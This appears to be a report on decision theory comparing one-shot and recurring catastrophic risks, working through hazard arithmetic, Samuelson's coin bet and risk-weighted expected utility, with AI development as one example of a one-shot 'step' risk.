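# One-shot and recurring catastrophic risk under risk-averse decision theories

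## One large risk and many small ones: the arithmetic

Decision theory studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. On the orthodox view, the chooser weighs every possible outcome by its probability and takes the option with the best average. Several rival theories give bad outcomes more weight than this, and they look most attractive when the bad outcome is a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an advanced AI system. A one-shot risk is a chance of catastrophe that a society faces only once, like the risk of a dangerous operation. A recurring risk returns in every period for as long as the situation lasts, like the risk of living below a volcano. A theory may treat these two kinds of risk differently.

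### Hazard, survival and ruin

The hazard rate, h, is the chance of catastrophe per year, given survival so far. If h is 0.1% every year, the chance of surviving one year is 0.999 and the chance of surviving n years is 0.999ⁿ. Cumulative risk, the chance that the catastrophe happens within n years, is therefore 1 − 0.999ⁿ. After 105 years it is about 10%. Adding up the 105 yearly risks gives 10.5%, which is slightly too high because each year's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened before. Cumulative risk passes 50% after 693 years and 99% after about 4,600 (own arithmetic), and it approaches certainty if the yearly risk never ends.

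The hazard rate need not stay constant. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), an economics paper on whether faster technological progress makes humanity safer, gives the general formula, in which the chance of surviving to a date is e raised to minus the area under the hazard curve up to that date. (The paper calls this area "cumulative risk", but here that phrase means a probability.) Surviving for ever is possible only if the total area is finite, which requires the hazard to fall quickly enough. A hazard that starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% a year has a total area of about 0.1, so the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 90%. The area is infinite if the hazard is constant, or if it shrinks only in proportion to one over the years elapsed.

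Ruin is a loss from which no later gain is possible, such as death. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the examples of a gambler who loses his whole fortune and cannot return to the game, and a species that has died out. For humanity, ruin covers more than extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also counts a permanent collapse to subsistence and a permanent worldwide tyranny, since each could destroy about as much of the future's value as extinction would.

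Taleb and colleagues warn that a tiny risk of ruin looks reasonable on its own, but so does the next one, and someone who keeps accepting such risks is eventually ruined with probability 1. At their example risk of one in ten thousand per exposure, the chance of ruin reaches 63% after ten thousand exposures (my calculation). They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

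The conclusion that ruin is eventually certain assumes that the exposures continue without limit and that the risk stays above some floor. A risk faced only once does not accumulate. Eventual ruin also does not make a future worthless. Greaves observes that humanity will go extinct some day whatever it does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is *premature* extinction. Under a yearly risk of 0.1%, ruin is certain in the long run, but it takes a thousand years on average, and those years have value.

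### Two contrasts under one phrase

"One large risk or many small ones" can mean two different comparisons. The first is between a single exposure to ruin and repeated exposure, such as a 10% chance of extinction today or a 0.1% chance every year for 105 years. The catastrophe is the same in both cases, so "large" and "small" describe its probability.

Suppose a river threatens ten towns. One big dam could protect all ten, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing this year and flooding them all. Or each town could have its own dam with the same chance of failing, independently of the others. "Large" and "small" here refer to the size of the loss. The expected number of towns lost is 0.01 under either plan. With ten dams, the chance of losing at least one town is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance with the single dam, but the chance of losing all ten falls from one in a thousand to one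 in 10³⁰ (own arithmetic). If one small dam breaks, nine towns are left to help rebuild. Taleb and colleagues similarly argue that complete destruction is more than ten times as bad as the destruction of a tenth.

A preference for the ten small dams is a case of catastrophe aversion, which means preferring many small losses to one large loss when the expected total is the same. It gives no obvious reason to prefer a yearly chance of extinction to a single chance, because extinction is a total loss whether it comes today or in year 80. The contrast between large and small losses is easy to confuse with the contrast between one-shot and recurring risks because the two often go together in ordinary life. People can usually survive small losses and so face them again, and later gains can make up for small losses but not for ruin.

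### Expected value and expected utility

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the decision to launch AI far more capable than humans to a heart patient's decision about surgery. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk of death every day, and the risk adds up. Surgery carries a much larger risk all at once, but a long life follows if it goes well.

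In an invented example, the patient will live two more years untreated, while the operation kills 30% of patients and gives the rest ten years. The operation's expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.7 × 10 = 7 years, well above the two years without it. It stays above two years until the risk of death reaches 80%.

Expected utility is the same kind of average, but over utilities, which need not be proportional to the amount of good. Perhaps the first extra years matter more to this patient than later ones, so that the utility of living some number of years is the square root of that number. Two certain years then have a utility of 1.41, and the operation has an expected utility of 0.7 × 3.16 = 2.21. The patient should still accept, but only if the risk of death is below about 55%. The added caution comes entirely from the shape of the utility function,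 since the probabilities are used in the same way as before.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory instead transforms the probabilities, giving worse outcomes extra weight even when utility is linear. Greaves uses expected value in her definitions for concreteness, but notes that anyone who favours another decision theory can substitute its measure. The choice of theory affects only what we do with the calculated hazards.

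### Step risks and state risks

Writers on threats to humanity's survival usually call recurring risks "state risks" and one-shot risks "step risks", terms that go back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes a state risk as one that comes from being in some state and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The entry describes a step risk as one that comes from moving into a new state and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this a "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020) but keeps the term "state risk".

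AI is the usual example of a step. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, describes a spike of risk when someone first creates a superintelligence. After that, total risk stops growing, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a system that shares human aims could prevent all other catastrophes. The second explanation is a large assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention a model by the economist Chad Jones in which technological progress resembles Russian roulette, because every new experiment carries its own risk. In that model, each danger is a step, and the steps together make a recurring risk.

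McAleese reports that Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at about one in a million per century from an asteroid and one in ten thousand per century from all natural causes together. Ord puts the risk from AI that does not share human aims at about one in ten during this century. The risk from natural causes works out to roughly one in a million a year. A yearly risk of 0.1% is a thousand times higher, so it could only come from things people do or make.

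Nobody can measure such a rate by counting. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that estimating a 1% chance accurately might take a thousand trials, whereas humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and try again. The 0.1% is therefore an assumption. Uncertainty about the true figure also affects the arithmetic. If the danger in every year depends on the same unknown fact (a common-cause risk), multiplying the yearly chances of survival, each averaged over that uncertainty, no longer gives the overall chance of survival.

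### The standard choice

The standard choice, as this report will call it, is between accepting a single risk p of ruin now and living with a yearly risk h indefinitely. Neither option is safe. In a revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize a growing literature for treating a halt to technological development as perfectly safe, which it is not if any risky technology already exists.

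To get the expected-value answer, assume that each year of survival has a value of 1 before discounting, and that surviving the one-shot risk ends the yearly one. Assume also a discount rate d, which makes years count for less the further away they are. At d = 1%, a year a century from now counts for a little over a third as much as a present one.

A safe future that lasts for ever is then worth 1/d. Accepting the one-shot risk gives a chance of 1 − p of having it, so that option is worth (1 − p)/d. Under the yearly risk, each future year shrinks twice, once through discounting and once through the chance that nobody reaches it. The two rates add, and the total is 1/(h + d). Accepting is better when

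(1 − p)/d > 1/(h + d), which is to say when p < h/(h + d).

With h = 0.1%, the formula gives these results (own arithmetic):

| Discount rate d | Worth of a safe future, in present years | Worth of a future with the yearly risk | Accept the one-shot risk if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 909 | 91% |

The last row has the surprising result that a society should accept a nine-in-ten chance of immediate ruin to remove a yearly risk of one in a thousand. The two middle columns show why. However low the discount rate, a future with the yearly risk is worth at most 1/h, or a thousand years, since that is how long it lasts on average. The value of a safe future grows without limit as d falls. At d = 0.01% it is worth eleven times as much as the risky one, so a one-in-eleven chance of it is as good as keeping the yearly risk.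 As d falls towards zero, the threshold rises towards 100%. At a high discount rate the threshold is low, because the distant years of a safe future hardly count. At 3%, the rate Bostrom treats as medium, the society should refuse any gamble with more than about a 3% chance of ruin.

Rejecting all discounting of the future as a mistake makes the problem worse. Other dangers would remain after the yearly risk had gone, and they reduce the value of later years just as a discount rate does. If the only such danger were natural risk, which Ord puts at about one in a million a year, d would be 0.0001% and the threshold would be 99.9%.

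The assumption that the hazard lasts indefinitely matters more than the assumption that the gamble removes it completely. Suppose the 0.1% hazard lasts for a century and then vanishes, as it might if humanity is passing through what Trammell and Aschenbrenner, using a phrase that goes back to Carl Sagan, call a "time of perils". At d = 0.01% the threshold drops from 91% to about 9.5%, which is the cumulative risk of that century. At d = 1% it only drops from 9% to 6% (own arithmetic). So for someone who cares about the far future, the threshold depends almost entirely on whether the yearly risk would have gone away by itself. With an indefinite hazard, if the gamble leaves a tenth of the risk in place, the 91% falls only to 82%.

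Taleb and colleagues would reject this calculation. They hold that a permanent loss is infinite, so no finite gain can outweigh even a small probability of it, and cost-benefit analysis no longer applies. Their rule is to change the options until none can end in ruin, which is good advice where such an option exists. But in the standard choice both options can end in ruin, and a theory that treats both as infinitely bad cannot rank them, whether p is 1% or 99%.

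The effect of risk aversion is hard to guess because both options can end in ruin. Extra weight on the worst outcome counts against the gamble, where ruin may come at once, but also against the yearly risk, where ruin comes sooner or later unless something stops it. Do theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes change the expected-value answer, and if so, do they have good reasons for it?

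## Samuelson's colleague: a bet refused once and accepted a hundred times

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, a bet he had offered some colleagues over lunch. Each could name a side of a coin, win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it did not. One colleague refused because he would feel a $100 loss more than a $200 gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets.

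The colleague was relying on the law of large numbers, and he thought repetition made a risk safer. A single toss loses money half the time. A hundred tosses bring in $5,000 on average, and they lose money only if he wins fewer than 34 of them. The chance of that is about 0.04% (own arithmetic). But a recurring risk of ruin becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts, so the two kinds of repetition must differ.

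### Samuelson's theorem

The colleague claimed to maximise expected utility, and Samuelson set out to prove that nobody who does so can hold both preferences. His proof starts from the last toss. Suppose the colleague has made ninety-nine tosses and may choose whether to make the hundredth. He refuses, since he refuses any single toss, so a contract that obliges him to make it is worse for him than a contract for ninety-nine. By the same reasoning, ninety-nine tosses are worse than ninety-eight, and so on down to one toss, which is worse than none.

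The proof assumes that the colleague would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), the philosopher Johanna Thoma puts that range at $9,900 below his present wealth to $19,800 above it. Under expected utility, he can refuse such a good bet only if extra money quickly loses its usefulness to him. Thoma calculates that once he was $2,000 richer, another dollar could add at most 0.2% of the utility of a dollar at the start. Samuelson conceded in a footnote that someone who would take the toss when richer might rationally accept a long series.

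Economists disagree about how much this concession allows. In *Adding Risks*, Ross (1999) argued that an expected-utility maximiser can rationally accept a long series of bets that he would refuse one at a time. In *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) finds the opposite for the utility functions that economists use most, under which people take more risks as they grow richer. In one of his examples, a person needs wealth of $401 to accept a single toss, $435 to accept two and $1,103 to accept eleven. Whelan considers only bets that cannot push anyone into debt, whereas Ross's result covers bets that could leave poor people with large debts.

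Whelan also calculates how risk-averse the colleague would have to be to refuse each bet if his wealth were a little over $10,000. He would refuse the hundred tosses only if his relative risk aversion, a standard measure of caution, were above 8.5, and the single toss only if it were above 48. Empirical estimates are well below 8.5, so his acceptance of the hundred tosses is normal and his refusal of the single toss is hard to explain.

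### How people treat repeated bets

Many people choose as the colleague did. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* lists eight studies in which people more often accepted a favourable bet with possible losses when they could play it many times. *Ambiguity aversion in the long run* (Liu and Colman, 2009) describes an experiment in which Montgomery and Adelbratt offered participants sets of 17 gambles with the expected value printed beside each one. For a single play, participants usually did not choose the gamble with the best expected value, and some said that expected value was irrelevant to a gamble played once. When they could repeat the gamble, they chose the one with the best expected value.

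Liu and Colman asked 69 students in Taiwan to imagine drawing a ball from one of two urns. One urn held 50 red and 50 green balls and paid 500 Taiwan dollars for a correct guess of the colour. The other held the two colours in unknown proportions and paid 600. Only 32% chose the unknown urn for a single draw, but 51% chose it for a hundred draws. The payoffs were hypothetical. A computer reset the unknown mixture before every draw, so good and bad mixtures could average out, which would have been impossible if the same mixture had been used for all hundred draws.

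One explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Liu and Colman cite an estimate that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. At that weight, a single toss is worth half of 200 minus half of 225, or −12.50 (the paper prints −25). Two tosses taken together are worth +37.50, because the chance of ending with a loss falls from a half to a quarter.

Another explanation is that people misjudge how repeating a gamble changes it. In *Investment decisions and time horizon*, Klos, Weber and Weber (2005) asked business graduate students to value simple gambles played once, 5 times or 50 times, and to describe the results they expected. The students correctly saw that the spread of total winnings grows with the number of plays, but they overestimated the chance of ending with a loss. Their sense of a gamble's risk followed that chance more closely than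 it followed the spread.

Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, found that many people who turned down a repeated gamble accepted it once they saw the distribution of total results. They also found that workers put more of their retirement savings into stocks after seeing long-term returns than after seeing one-year returns. These people wanted the long-run result but could not see it when they considered one play at a time. The experiments therefore give only weak support to the idea that refusing a single bet expresses a considered attitude to risk. None of the gambles could stop a player from playing again.

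### Buchak's formula

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) lets the colleague be rational without any change in the value of money to him. The formula is

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The utilities run from u₁ for the worst outcome to uₙ for the best, and pᵢ is the probability of getting uᵢ or better. The chooser starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the risk function r.

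The risk function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious function is r(x) = x², under which a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%. Suppose the colleague has this function and that his utility equals his dollars. The worst result of one toss is −100, and he has a 50% chance of ending 300 above that:

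REU = −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25

He refuses a single toss. Two tosses can end at −$200, +$100 or +$400, with a three-quarters chance of at least +$100 and a one-quarter chance of +$400. Squaring these chances makes the pair worth −200 + 0.5625 × 300 + 0.0625 × 300 = −$12.50, so he refuses that too. Three tosses are worth about $9, and he accepts any series of three or more. The figures in the table are my own calculations.

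| Number of tosses | Expected value | REU with r(x) = x² | REU per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $500 | $236 | $23.60 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,155 | $41.55 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $47,324 | $47.32 |

Thoma gives $4,004.56 for a hundred tosses, but the formula yields about $4,155. The difference does not affect her argument.

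With r(x) = x², the REU of a gamble equals the average of the lower of two independent tries at it. This falls short of the expected gain by an amount that depends on the spread of the results. The spread grows only with the square root of the number of tosses, while the expected gain grows in proportion to that number. Going from one toss to a hundred therefore multiplies the expected gain by 100 and the shortfall by about 11. As the number of tosses increases, the REU per toss approaches the expected $50, a result that Buchak proved in general for independent repetitions.

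### Thoma's objection: a lifetime of small bets

Thoma uses this result to argue against the theory. She points out that nobody faces a small risk in isolation, because every journey to work and every choice of restaurant is one of thousands. So what an REU maximiser should do depends on how she handles a series of choices.

Under resolute choice, the colleague compares whole plans in advance, picks the best and keeps to it. If Samuelson offers his toss on a hundred successive days, the best plan is to accept every time, so a resolute colleague accepts every day. Under period-by-period evaluation, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice, the colleague reasons backwards from the last day. A sophisticated colleague would refuse the hundredth toss on its own, so on day 99 he in effect faces a single toss and refuses that too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so he refuses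 every toss and misses an almost certain gain of several thousand dollars.

He would even pay a large sum, up to the REU of the whole series, to bind himself beforehand to accept, although nothing stops him from accepting for free. Several critics of expected utility have defended resolute choice for this reason. Thoma adds that if the colleague never knows which toss will be the last, he cannot reason backward from it, and evaluating the bets period by period may also lead him to accept.

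Thoma's second step starts from the common view among decision theorists that a person should try to choose as she would if she took everything relevant into account. Under REU, that includes every other gamble in her life, even those unrelated to the present choice. In Thoma's example, a commuter can cycle to work or take an unreliable train, with the same utilities at stake as in Samuelson's bet. She cycles if she plans two days together but takes the train if she plans three. A resolute chooser who considers her whole life will treat small gambles almost exactly as an expected-utility maximiser does. She would therefore accept the single toss, so REU no longer justifies the colleague's refusal.

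Buchak's defenders could reply that people may frame their decisions as they like. Thoma objects that the same person with the same risk function could then accept every toss, refuse every toss or accept some of them, depending on how many she considered together. The theory would give little guidance, and the risk function would no longer describe a steady trait such as prudence. Relaxing the demand for resoluteness has the same effect.

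Her argument is strong against REU as an account of everyday caution. As she makes clear, it applies only to small stakes and to people who face a great many reasonably independent risky choices.

### Wilkinson's reply

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, accepts that repetition pushes cautious theories towards expected value. Suppose option L has a higher expected value than option M. He proves that, for any continuous risk function, if the choice recurs often enough with independent results, choosing L every time has a higher REU than choosing M every time. He also proves that even if the choice never recurs, L followed by enough other risky decisions has a higher REU than M followed by the same decisions. He gives parallel theorems for expected utility with a curved utility function.

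The theorems have several exceptions. If two options have the same expected value and one is riskier, a cautious chooser prefers the safer one however often the choice comes up. Repetition also never changes the mind of someone whose willingness to take a bet does not depend on past wins and losses. And because the theorems describe what happens as the number of choices grows without bound, for any finite number some person is cautious enough to choose differently from someone who maximizes expected value.

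In Wilkinson's main example, one charity is certain to cure one person of blindness, while another has a 1% chance of curing 101. He reports that a donor with r(x) = x² prefers the gamble after only 11 repetitions. Under Buchak's formula, she does not prefer it until about 320,000 repetitions (own arithmetic), or one donation a day for nearly 900 years. After 10,000 repetitions, the gamble is worth about 9,530 cures to her, against 10,000 certain ones. The correction helps Wilkinson's case, since a donor with quite ordinary caution would choose the certain cure all her life.

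The number is so large because the gamble is only 1% better than the certain cure. Samuelson's bet, which started the debate, is far more generous. A resolute colleague who refused it every day for a hundred days would need a risk function of about x¹⁵⁰⁰, under which a 99.9% chance of a prize counts for less than a quarter of the prize (own arithmetic). Wilkinson argues that the attitudes needed to justify ordinary caution are not so extreme, but this holds only for finely balanced choices, not for Samuelson's bet.

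A single decision can have stakes so high that the many ordinary gambles ahead don't dilute it, even for a moderately cautious person, and this is the exception that matters most for catastrophe. Wilkinson's examples include Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons against Japan. He argues that a theory that differs from expected value only in such cases is still a real alternative, because a moral theory most needs to get those cases right. This is compatible with Thoma's conclusion about small stakes, but Wilkinson and Thoma disagree about whether a theory built on examples of everyday caution is still worth having if it can no longer account for them.

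The last exception arises under period-by-period evaluation. Early in life, the risky choices still to come move a person towards maximizing expected value. She becomes cautious again as the end approaches, because no risky choices follow her final one. Even the early effect requires that the later choices involve some risk. Samuelson's colleague expects to refuse every later toss, so he faces no later risk and refuses from the start.

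Wilkinson's theorems for expected utility are stated too broadly. They require only that risk aversion steadily rises or steadily falls with wealth. Consider a person with utility −e^(−0.005x) − e^(−0.01x), where x is wealth in dollars. Her risk aversion falls as she gets richer, but she refuses Samuelson's toss at every level of wealth. Samuelson's theorem therefore implies that she must refuse any number of tosses, but Wilkinson's implies that she should accept once there are enough of them (own arithmetic). His proof treats the tiny chance of the worst total as negligible, but for her the harm of that total grows faster than its probability shrinks as tosses are added. The REU theorems avoid this problem when utility is linear.

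### A hundred rounds with a chance of ruin

If each round of Samuelson's bet also carries a 1% chance of permanently losing everything, which ends the game, and the player otherwise tosses the coin as before, then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of players finish a hundred rounds. Assume that a player starts with $3,000 and that his utility equals his wealth in dollars (all figures are my own arithmetic).

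An expected-value maximiser accepts one round, because it leaves him with 0.99 × 3,050 = $3,019.50 on average. He refuses a contract for a hundred rounds, because it leaves him with 0.366 × 8,000, or about $2,930. His preferences are the reverse of the colleague's, although he is neutral about risk. Each win increases the fortune that the next round puts at risk, and once he owns more than $4,950, another round loses money on average.

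Someone who follows REU with r(x) = x² refuses even the single round, which is worth $2,916 to him. The contract for a hundred rounds is worth only about $960, because his 37% chance of finishing them is weighted as 13%. The contract's REU is 33% of its expected value, and this percentage keeps falling as rounds are added. Without the chance of ruin, it would be 89%. So repetition moves REU away from expected value here, even for a resolute chooser.

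When a bet can ruin the player, the premise that the rounds are independent and their results add up fails. In Samuelson's game, the sixtieth toss pays the same whatever happened in the first fifty-nine, and a win cancels two losses. A player ruined before the sixtieth toss never reaches it, and he loses everything he had won. The law of large numbers therefore doesn't protect him. The players' results don't cluster around the average of $2,930, because 63% end with nothing and 37% with about $8,000 each.

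Wilkinson's theorem about choices that never recur does not apply here, for a related reason. It assumes that the same later gambles follow however the present one turns out, but after ruin there are no later gambles. Thoma's argument does not apply either, because it concerns small stakes and the player is risking a whole fortune.

Samuelson observed that a casino can make its chance of bankruptcy very small but never zero. Whelan's most cautious gamblers refuse any bet with the slightest chance of leaving them with nothing, because their utility falls without limit as their wealth approaches zero. Their rule works for a gambler who can decline to bet but, like the rule of Taleb and colleagues, it cannot settle the standard choice.

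## Taking one large risk to end a yearly one

Risk-weighted expected utility can rank taking one large risk against continuing to face a yearly one, because it treats extinction as a finite loss. The ranking depends on which outcomes the chooser distinguishes and on whether she evaluates the yearly risk as a whole or one year at a time.

### Survival or extinction as the only outcomes

Suppose a chooser cares only about whether humanity is alive at some fixed date, so she gives extinction a utility of 0 and survival a utility of 1. Under Buchak's formula, an option with survival probability s is worth r(s). If r always rises with probability, she ranks the options by s, as an expected-utility maximiser does.

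Risk aversion lowers the score of every option without changing their order. Under the risk function r(x) = x¹⁰, a 90% chance of survival scores only 0.35, but an 89% chance scores even lower. A 10% risk of extinction today leaves a 90.00% chance of survival, while a yearly risk of 0.1% for 105 years leaves 90.03%. Risk-averse and risk-seeking agents should therefore both slightly prefer the yearly risk.

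The longer the yearly risk would last, the larger the one-shot risk a chooser of this kind should accept to remove it. If the yearly risk lasts a century, she should accept any one-shot risk below 9.5%. If it lasts a thousand years, the limit is 63%. If it never ends, she should accept anything short of certain extinction. Maximizing expected value leads to the same choice when distant years count in full (own arithmetic). Risk aversion does not avoid that conclusion as long as extinction tomorrow and extinction in the year 3000 count as the same outcome.

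### Judging the yearly risk one year at a time

So far the chooser has multiplied the yearly chances of survival together and applied the risk function to the result. She could instead start from the last year and work back. A 99.9% chance of surviving the last year is worth r(0.999). That value becomes the prize for surviving the year before, so two years are worth r(0.999)², and 105 years are worth r(0.999)¹⁰⁵.

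For r(x) = xᵏ, judging the 105 years one at a time gives the same result as judging them as a whole, since (0.999ᵏ)¹⁰⁵ equals (0.999¹⁰⁵)ᵏ. The results differ for someone who gives extra weight to certainty, with r(1) = 1 but r(p) = 0.95p for every p below 1. One exposure to a 10% risk is worth 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, to her, and so are 105 years at 0.1% if she judges them as a whole. If she judges them year by year, they are worth only (0.95 × 0.999)¹⁰⁵, or about 0.004, because she applies the 5% penalty for uncertainty 105 times. She would then prefer a 99.5% chance of immediate extinction to the 105 years of yearly risk (own arithmetic).

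In general, dividing a survival risk into stages makes it look worse when

r(ab) > r(a)r(b),

where a and b are the chances of surviving two successive stages. On the left, the chooser weights the chance of surviving both. On the right, she weights each chance and multiplies the weights. Power functions such as x² give equality. The economists Epper and Fehr-Duda, in *Risk in Time*, extend the condition to any number of stages for what they call survival trees. At each stage of such a tree, the chooser either drops to the worse outcome or keeps a chance of the better one, which is the structure of a yearly extinction risk. They also note that two stages look worst when they are equally risky. For a given cumulative risk and number of years, a constant hazard rate is therefore the pattern that such a person dislikes most.

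How much worse the staged risk looks depends on how steeply r falls just below certainty. Epper and Fehr-Duda illustrate their argument with Drazen Prelec's function, r(p) = exp(−√(−ln p)), which has no jump but gives a 99.9% chance a weight of 96.9%. The fall is less steep in the economist Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to results below the gamble's overall value. The table shows what survival is worth under each attitude, with those results counted double in Gul's theory (own arithmetic).

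| Attitude to risk | One exposure to a 10% risk | 105 yearly exposures to 0.1%, judged year by year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| r(x) = x² | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Prelec's function | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| r(p) = 0.95p below certainty | 0.86 | 0.004 |

The values in the last two rows also depend on the length of a period. If the chooser with the 0.95 rule judged the same 105 years month by month, the value would fall from 0.004 to about 10⁻²⁸, although the danger is the same. The theory provides no basis for choosing a year or a month as the unit, which is a strong reason to distrust these low numbers.

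### Segal's two axioms

Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, analysed preferences over lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. Each way of judging the yearly risk rests on an axiom about such lotteries. Under the reduction axiom, a person cares only about the final probabilities, which she finds by multiplying the probabilities at each stage. Under the compound independence axiom, a person who prefers one lottery to another also prefers it as a prize in a larger lottery. Segal interprets the evidence as showing that people sometimes violate reduction but seem to respect compound independence.

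Reduction and compound independence are each compatible with any preferences over simple lotteries. But Segal points out that together they imply expected utility if preferences are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in probabilities never makes a lottery's value jump. So anyone with a continuous but curved risk function must violate one of the two axioms in some cases. A resolute chooser keeps reduction and judges the century as a whole, while a period-by-period chooser keeps compound independence and may find a century of small risks much worse than its total risk suggests.

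### Allais's paradox and Dillenberger's theorem

Many people do seem to give extra weight to certainty. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to this in 1953, and *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) describes a later version of his example by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Of their 95 participants, 80% chose a certain prize of 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with the probabilities divided by four, so an expected-utility maximiser who takes the certain 3,000 must also take the 25% chance of 3,000.

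Under Buchak's formula, with a utility of 0 for winning nothing, the first preference means that u(3,000) exceeds r(0.8) × u(4,000). The second means that r(0.2) × u(4,000) exceeds r(0.25) × u(3,000). Together they require r(0.2) to exceed r(0.25) × r(0.8), which is the condition for disliking staged risks. If r(x) = x², the two sides are equal, so this function cannot produce this version of the paradox whatever the utilities are (own arithmetic).

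Dillenberger turned the pattern into an axiom, negative certainty independence. Suppose someone prefers a gamble to a certain prize. If we replace the same share of both options with a third lottery, the prize loses the special appeal of certainty, so the axiom requires her still to prefer the option that contains the gamble. Someone who picks the 80% chance of 4,000 must therefore also pick the 20% chance. People rarely break this rule when the prizes are gains. In an experiment by John Conlisk, 119 of 236 participants violated expected utility, but only 16 did so in the direction the axiom forbids.

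Dillenberger proved that a person satisfies this axiom if and only if she has a preference for one-shot resolution of uncertainty, which means she never prefers a lottery in stages to the single-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. The theorem covers continuous preferences over lotteries with known probabilities and finitely many money prizes. It assumes that people judge lotteries in stages by working backwards, and that they do not mind when a lottery resolves as long as it resolves all at once.

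Thoma notes in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that Buchak's theory is formally equivalent to John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility. Dillenberger proves that a rank-dependent chooser satisfies the axiom only if she maximises expected utility, and an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between one stage and many. So no one with a continuous, curved risk function prefers one-shot resolution for every lottery. Someone with such a function can prefer it when survival and extinction are the only outcomes, because r(ab) > r(a)r(b) is enough there, but she will have the opposite preference for some lottery with three prizes.

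Dillenberger gives an example with r(x) = x² and prizes of 0, 1 and 2, which could stand for centuries of survival. A fair coin decides between one certain century and a gamble with a 71% chance of two centuries and a 29% chance of none. Squaring 0.71 gives about a half, so the gamble is worth one century, and so is the whole lottery if it is judged in stages. Judged by its final probabilities, the lottery is worth only 0.85 centuries, so someone who follows this rule would rather face it in stages. The 0.95 rule is not continuous, so the theorem does not cover it, but it also values a similar lottery more in stages, at 1 compared with 0.975 at once (own arithmetic). Gul's disappointment aversion satisfies the axiom, but the table shows that this makes little difference to a yearly risk of 0.1%.

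Dillenberger also shows that, for a wide class of cautious preferences, including many rank-dependent ones, some way of dividing a lottery into stages makes it worth barely more than its worst prize. His method decides the lottery by a long series of fair coin tosses. A person with r(x) = x² treats each 50% chance of success as 25%, so she judges the series as if failures were bound to outnumber successes. A yearly extinction risk instead has a tiny chance of disaster at each stage, and she judges it no more harshly in stages than as a whole.

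There is some evidence that people dislike staged risks, but it is limited. Dillenberger reports an experiment in which Bellemare and colleagues had all participants commit a fixed amount to a gamble for three periods. Participants who expected to hear the result of every draw invested less than those who would hear only the final result. In an experiment by Yoram Halevy, about 40% of participants fitted a model of the kind Dillenberger studies, and they put a lower price on a lottery that resolved gradually. Both experiments used small sums of money. Dillenberger also acknowledges that some evidence about losses conflicts with his axiom, which is a problem for applying it to extinction.

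### When the years of survival count

Extinction in a thousand years is better than extinction tomorrow, but a decision-maker who considers only whether extinction happens ignores this. In the standard choice, suppose again that each year of survival has a value of 1 before discounting at the rate d.

Under Buchak's formula, each further year is an improvement that people get only if humanity survives long enough to reach it. The chance of reaching year t is about e⁻ʰᵗ. With r(x) = xᵏ, the chooser weights that chance as e⁻ᵏʰᵗ, so she treats the yearly risk as if it were k times as large. Adding up the discounted years gives a value of 1/(d + kh), where expected value gives 1/(h + d). The one-shot gamble is worth (1 − p)ᵏ/d, since it leads either to nothing or to a safe future worth 1/d. She accepts it when

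(1 − p)ᵏ > d/(d + kh).

The table gives the largest one-shot risk she should accept when h is 0.1% (own arithmetic).

| Risk function | d = 1% | d = 0.1% | d = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (expected value) | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| x² | 8.7% | 42% | 78% |
| x⁵ | 7.8% | 30% | 54% |
| x¹⁰ | 6.7% | 21% | 37% |

Risk weighting lowers the limit because the gamble's whole risk is of immediate extinction, the worst outcome, whereas under the yearly risk humanity usually survives for centuries. A chooser who gives the worst outcomes extra weight therefore has a reason to prefer the yearly risk. At d = 0.1%, a chooser with r(x) = x² should refuse a 45% gamble even though it has the higher expected value.

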